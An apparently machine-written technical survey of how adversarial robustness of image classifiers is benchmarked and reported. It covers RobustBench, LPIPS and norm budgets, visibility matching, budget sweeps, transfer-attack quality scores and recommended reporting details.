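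*RobustBench* built a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in its largest table, for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table for ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 has 30 models, and the one for CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5 has 20.

Scores on the leaderboard can stay valid for years. In 2020, the leading CIFAR-10 model on the website of RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) had a robust accuracy of 65.87%. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists the same score for that model in a snapshot from March 2026. DiffPure's accuracy, by contrast, fell from 70.64% to about 46% once evaluators attacked it with full gradients. The 2020 table also included weak defences, of which four kept less than 1.4% accuracy and one kept 0.00%, no better than an ordinary classifier.

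According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a deeper network by Bartoldson and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in June 2026. The paper's own tests used only a quarter of the test images and left out the FAB attack, but their scores were within about half a percentage point of the leaderboard's.

The leaderboard achieves this consistency by restricting which models it accepts. A model must always give the same output for the same input, have usable gradients and run no optimisation during classification. DiffPure breaks the first rule because it adds random noise, and a purifier that searches for its output, as IMPRESS does, breaks the third. RobustBench explains that adaptive attacks are time-consuming and can't be standardised, although it welcomes results from them. The leaderboard therefore can't establish how diffusion purifiers compare with trained defences.

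A good rank under one norm is also weak evidence of robustness under the others. *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap between norms of 23.5 percentage points across ten models from the CIFAR-10 table.

### What an LPIPS figure leaves open

RobustBench notes when a paper used an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. LPIPS budgets with the same number can differ far more, because the LPIPS version, backbone and image size affect the distance. Even when two evaluators use the same settings, one may report a higher robust accuracy because they used a weaker optimiser, such as PPGD.

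Choosing equal budgets for two backbones can decide which defence looks better. Laidlaw and colleagues trained PAT-self with a budget of 0.5 and PAT-AlexNet with a budget of 1. The average distance of the CIFAR-10 test attacks was 0.88 when measured with a PAT-trained ResNet-50, which is 76% above PAT-self's training budget, and 1.13 when measured with AlexNet, which is 13% above PAT-AlexNet's.

When the researchers reduced the AlexNet budget to 0.7 to make the comparison fairer, PAT-AlexNet's union accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.7%, below PAT-self's 21.9%. PAT-self's advantage may not be real either, because 0.7 is only an approximate match.

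### Matching budgets by visibility

Evaluators can avoid converting between distances by asking people which perturbations they notice. Laidlaw and colleagues used their visibility study to choose a small, a medium and a large bound for each attack, intending bounds with the same label to be about equally visible.

The match is rough, since at the medium bounds people noticed 9% of PPGD's perturbations and 42% of the recolouring attack's. The study's figures allow a closer match if one ignores labels such as "medium" and picks, for each attack, the bound at which people noticed between 9% and 17% of the perturbations. The last column gives the attack's success against a classifier trained to resist that same attack.

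| Attack | Bound | Noticed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | Small | 14% | 76.5% |
| PPGD | Medium | 9% | 68.6% |
| L2 | Medium | 12% | 59.0% |
| L-infinity | Medium | 11% | 44.3% |
| Bending | Medium | 17% | 34.7% |
| JPEG | Medium | 16% | 25.2% |
| Recolouring | Small | 14% | 14.8% |

When the attacks are matched this way, LPA succeeds five times as often as recolouring. At its stronger, medium bound, recolouring succeeds 30.8% of the time but is far more conspicuous than the other attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues' union accuracies for ImageNet-100 include recolouring at this medium bound.

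The ranking also depends on how visible the changes are. In the table, the L-infinity attack leads bending by almost ten points, but at their large bounds, where people noticed 39% and 37% of the changes, the two are nearly tied at 55.7% and 55.4%.

Matching perturbations by visibility comes closest to what a perceptual budget is meant to achieve, but it requires many human judgments. The study collected about 670 answers for each bound, and chance alone can still move a figure near 14% by two or three points. The results also don't transfer well to new attacks or image sets, which have to be tested with new viewers.

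### Sweeping the budget

The ranking of two models can change with the perturbation budget. Suppose model A keeps 60% accuracy at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255, while model B keeps 50% and 40%. Model A ranks higher at 4/255 but lower at 8/255, so reporting only one budget would hide the change. A curve of accuracy against budget shows both results.

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai and colleagues plotted accuracy against attack strength for 16 CIFAR-10 models. They used nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, with L-infinity budgets up to 0.1 and LPIPS budgets up to 0.5. For each image and kind of attack, they used a binary search to find the weakest setting that made the model misclassify the image, then calculated the accuracy at every strength from these results.

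To combine the 180 results, they compare the model with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on the attack in question:

$$\text{competitiveness ratio} = 100 \times \frac{\text{model's accuracy under the attack}}{\text{specialist's accuracy under the attack}}$$

If a model has 40% accuracy under one attack and the specialist has 50%, the ratio is 80%. If the model has 2% under another attack and the specialist has 60%, the ratio is 3.3%. The two ratios average about 42%, but the worst case is 3.3%. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy prevents one very hard attack from lowering every model's score, as it would with union accuracy.

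Different models rank first on average and in the worst case. A model trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks with extra data had the best average, 67.76. A model trained on LPIPS attacks with an added penalty had the best worst-case ratio, which was only 3.30. Larger networks usually help under a single norm, but they didn't reliably help here. Among models trained with PAT, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

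A ratio can hide low absolute accuracy, because a model scores 100 whenever it matches a weak specialist. The average also depends on where each sweep stops. For example, the LPIPS sweep ends at 0.5, although some of the models were trained with a budget of 1. The tenth steps of two attacks may not be equally visible, so the sweep doesn't solve the problem of matching budgets.

Dai and colleagues also measure how suddenly robustness drops. They divide the change in a model's accuracy between two attacks by the difference in the attacks' difficulty, and report the largest result. This number can become very large when two attacks are almost equally difficult. For example, PAT's score of 5,823 could come from a 58-point fall in accuracy between attacks whose difficulty differs by 0.01 points.

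Cost is the other drawback. To make the sweep affordable, the benchmark runs only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and it covers only CIFAR-10.

### One norm budget and several quality scores

Evaluators more often fix a norm budget and report perceptual distances beside the success rate. Dai, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) for transfer attacks, which compute a perturbation on one model and use it against others. They tested seven published attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. They averaged the success rate over the model used to make the perturbations and seven others.

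The table shows four of their nine quality scores. MS-SSIM is SSIM calculated at several image sizes. NIQE measures how natural an image looks without using the original. Lower is better for LPIPS, NIQE and FID.

| Attack | Success | LPIPS | MS-SSIM | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 0.155 | 0.953 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 0.289 | 0.923 | 13.08 | 59.9 |
| MDCSMI | 46.7% | 0.343 | 0.903 | 23.74 | 73.3 |
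| DIM | 57.1% | 0.296 | 0.912 | 10.34 | 76.4 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 0.262 | 0.902 | 7.88 | 97.5 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 0.214 | 0.933 | 7.08 | 112.3 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 0.293 | 0.879 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

All seven attacks had the same norm budget, but their LPIPS distances range from 0.155 to 0.343. OPS has the best NIQE quality score but the worst MS-SSIM and FID, so a paper that reported only one of these scores could present OPS as the attack that degrades images least or most.

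FID rises with the attack success rate in every row. It compares groups of images using features from Inception, an image classifier, and one of the attacked models was Inception-V3. A perturbation that fools many classifiers probably also shifts those features, whether or not people can see it, so FID may partly be another measure of attack success.

Evaluators can compare attacks without a norm budget only by success and image quality. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that alters an image inside a diffusion model, using the target classifier's output probabilities, and sets no final limit on the pixel changes. Across eleven classifiers, their basic attack reduced average accuracy to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6. The best transfer attack they tested reduced it to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0.

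The attack does better on both measures, so the comparison doesn't require weighing image quality against attack strength. But the FID comparison may favour it, because a transfer attack, unlike an attack on one classifier, has to disturb features that many networks share, probably including Inception's.

Comparing attacks at a fixed budget can also make a weak attack seem better at preserving image quality. An earlier benchmark of 23 transfer attacks found that nearly all of them damaged images more than plain PGD at 16/255. Dai, Zhang and colleagues object that PGD succeeded only 32% of the time at that budget. They varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates. The stronger attacks needed a much smaller budget to reach 32%, and at that success rate they had better quality scores than PGD.

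Attacks with the same success rate can differ widely in perceptual distance. In a second test, at a success rate of about 63%, an improved version of OPS had an LPIPS distance of 0.042, while PS Attack, which uses a model of what people can notice, had a distance of 0.320. Matching success rates is useful for comparing attacks, but it doesn't give a classifier a robustness score, and the success rate depends on which classifiers the evaluator attacks.

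Dai, Zhang and colleagues produced the improved version of OPS by adding a penalty on the largest pixel change, a modification they applied to all seven attacks. With MI-FGSM, the penalty lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and raised the success rate slightly, to 44.2%. The largest change generally stayed at the full 16/255. The researchers suggest that fewer colour values reached this limit, a difference the L-infinity norm doesn't capture because it measures only the largest change.

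The best penalty also depends on the quality score. Penalising the L1 norm instead gave a better NIQE (7.68 compared with 10.36) but a worse LPIPS distance (0.241 compared with 0.198). No viewers were asked which version looks better, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### An attack, a JPEG and a crop

A distance such as 0.067 means little to most readers by itself. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, that changes how confident a model appears in its answer to a question about an image without changing the answer. For comparison, the paper also measures two harmless operations, saving the images as high-quality JPEGs and, separately, cropping them by two pixels and resizing them.

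| Change | Mean LPIPS (AlexNet) | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

LPIPS and SSIM rank the three changes in the same order but space them very differently. The attack's LPIPS distance is 91% of the crop's and about 11 times the JPEG's. If distance is measured as 1 − SSIM, the attack's is 0.108 and the crop's is 0.304, so the attack's distance is 36% of the crop's and a little over three times the JPEG's.

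An LPIPS budget of 0.08 would allow both an average attack and an average crop, but a minimum SSIM of 0.85 would allow the attack and exclude the crop by a wide margin. Even a slight displacement lowers SSIM, because it compares windows at the same position in both images.

An attack may be easier to see than a crop with a similar LPIPS distance. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that LPIPS reacts to shifts too small for people to notice, so it may overstate how visible a crop is. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the perturbation as small but don't call it invisible, because close inspection reveals it in a minority of images.

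Averages obscure the images with the largest LPIPS distances. Across twelve combinations of model and question set, mean distances ranged from 0.051 to 0.080, but the largest distance for a single image was 0.385. The protective perturbations that Yang and colleagues tested had higher mean distances at an equivalent norm budget. A calibration between L-infinity and LPIPS therefore applies only to one attack on one kind of image.

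The study shows a good way to check a hard bound. The researchers saved all 120,000 attacked images as ordinary 8-bit files and confirmed that no perturbation exceeded 8/255. They also found that 7,042 perturbations had disappeared when the colour values were converted to whole numbers. An evaluator who measured the images before saving them would have counted these perturbations, even though the saved files don't contain them.

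### What a report should state

A reader can compare two results only if both reports give the same details. These details differ somewhat for attacks, trained defences and purifiers.

| | Attack | Trained defence | Purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Norm, or LPIPS with its version, weights, backbone and image size | The same, for training and for testing | The same, for the attacker's limit and for the purifier's |
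| Budget | Limit on each image, and whether it is hard or soft | Training budget and test budget | Limit on the purifier's change, or the noise level if there is no limit |
| Violations | Share of final images over the limit | Share of test images over the limit | Share of purified images over the limit |
| Reference image | Clean image | Clean image | Perturbed image for the purifier's limit, clean image for fidelity |
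| Adaptive attack | What the attacker knows, the loss and the number of steps | Strongest result from several attacks, including one designed for the defence | Gradients through the whole purifier, and what the attacker knows about its noise |

A complete description of an LPIPS budget might be "unsquared, unweighted LPIPS with AlexNet, on 224×224 images, with a hard limit of 0.5 from the clean image". Without "unsquared", a reader could assume a looser budget.

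An attack's success rate falls when perturbations that exceed the budget are not counted as successes. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 900 of 1,000 images, but 300 of those 900 perturbations exceed the budget. Its success rate within the budget is 60%, not 90%. Dropping the 300 images from the total would give 600 out of 700, or 86%, which is also misleading because the attack failed to find a permitted perturbation for them. Violations can change the rate substantially for an attack such as Fast-LPA, which often exceeds its limit.

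A report on a trained defence should give its clean accuracy, its accuracy under each attack, and its union accuracy. Without the per-attack accuracies, a reader can't tell whether a low union accuracy comes from one attack or from all of them. If the budgets are perceptual, the evaluation should search them with at least two different optimisers.

For a purifier, the distance between its output and the perturbed image shows whether it stayed within its own limit, and the distance between its output and the clean image shows how much of the original it preserved. The report should also state how many noise draws the attacker averaged over and how many times the attacker may submit the same image.
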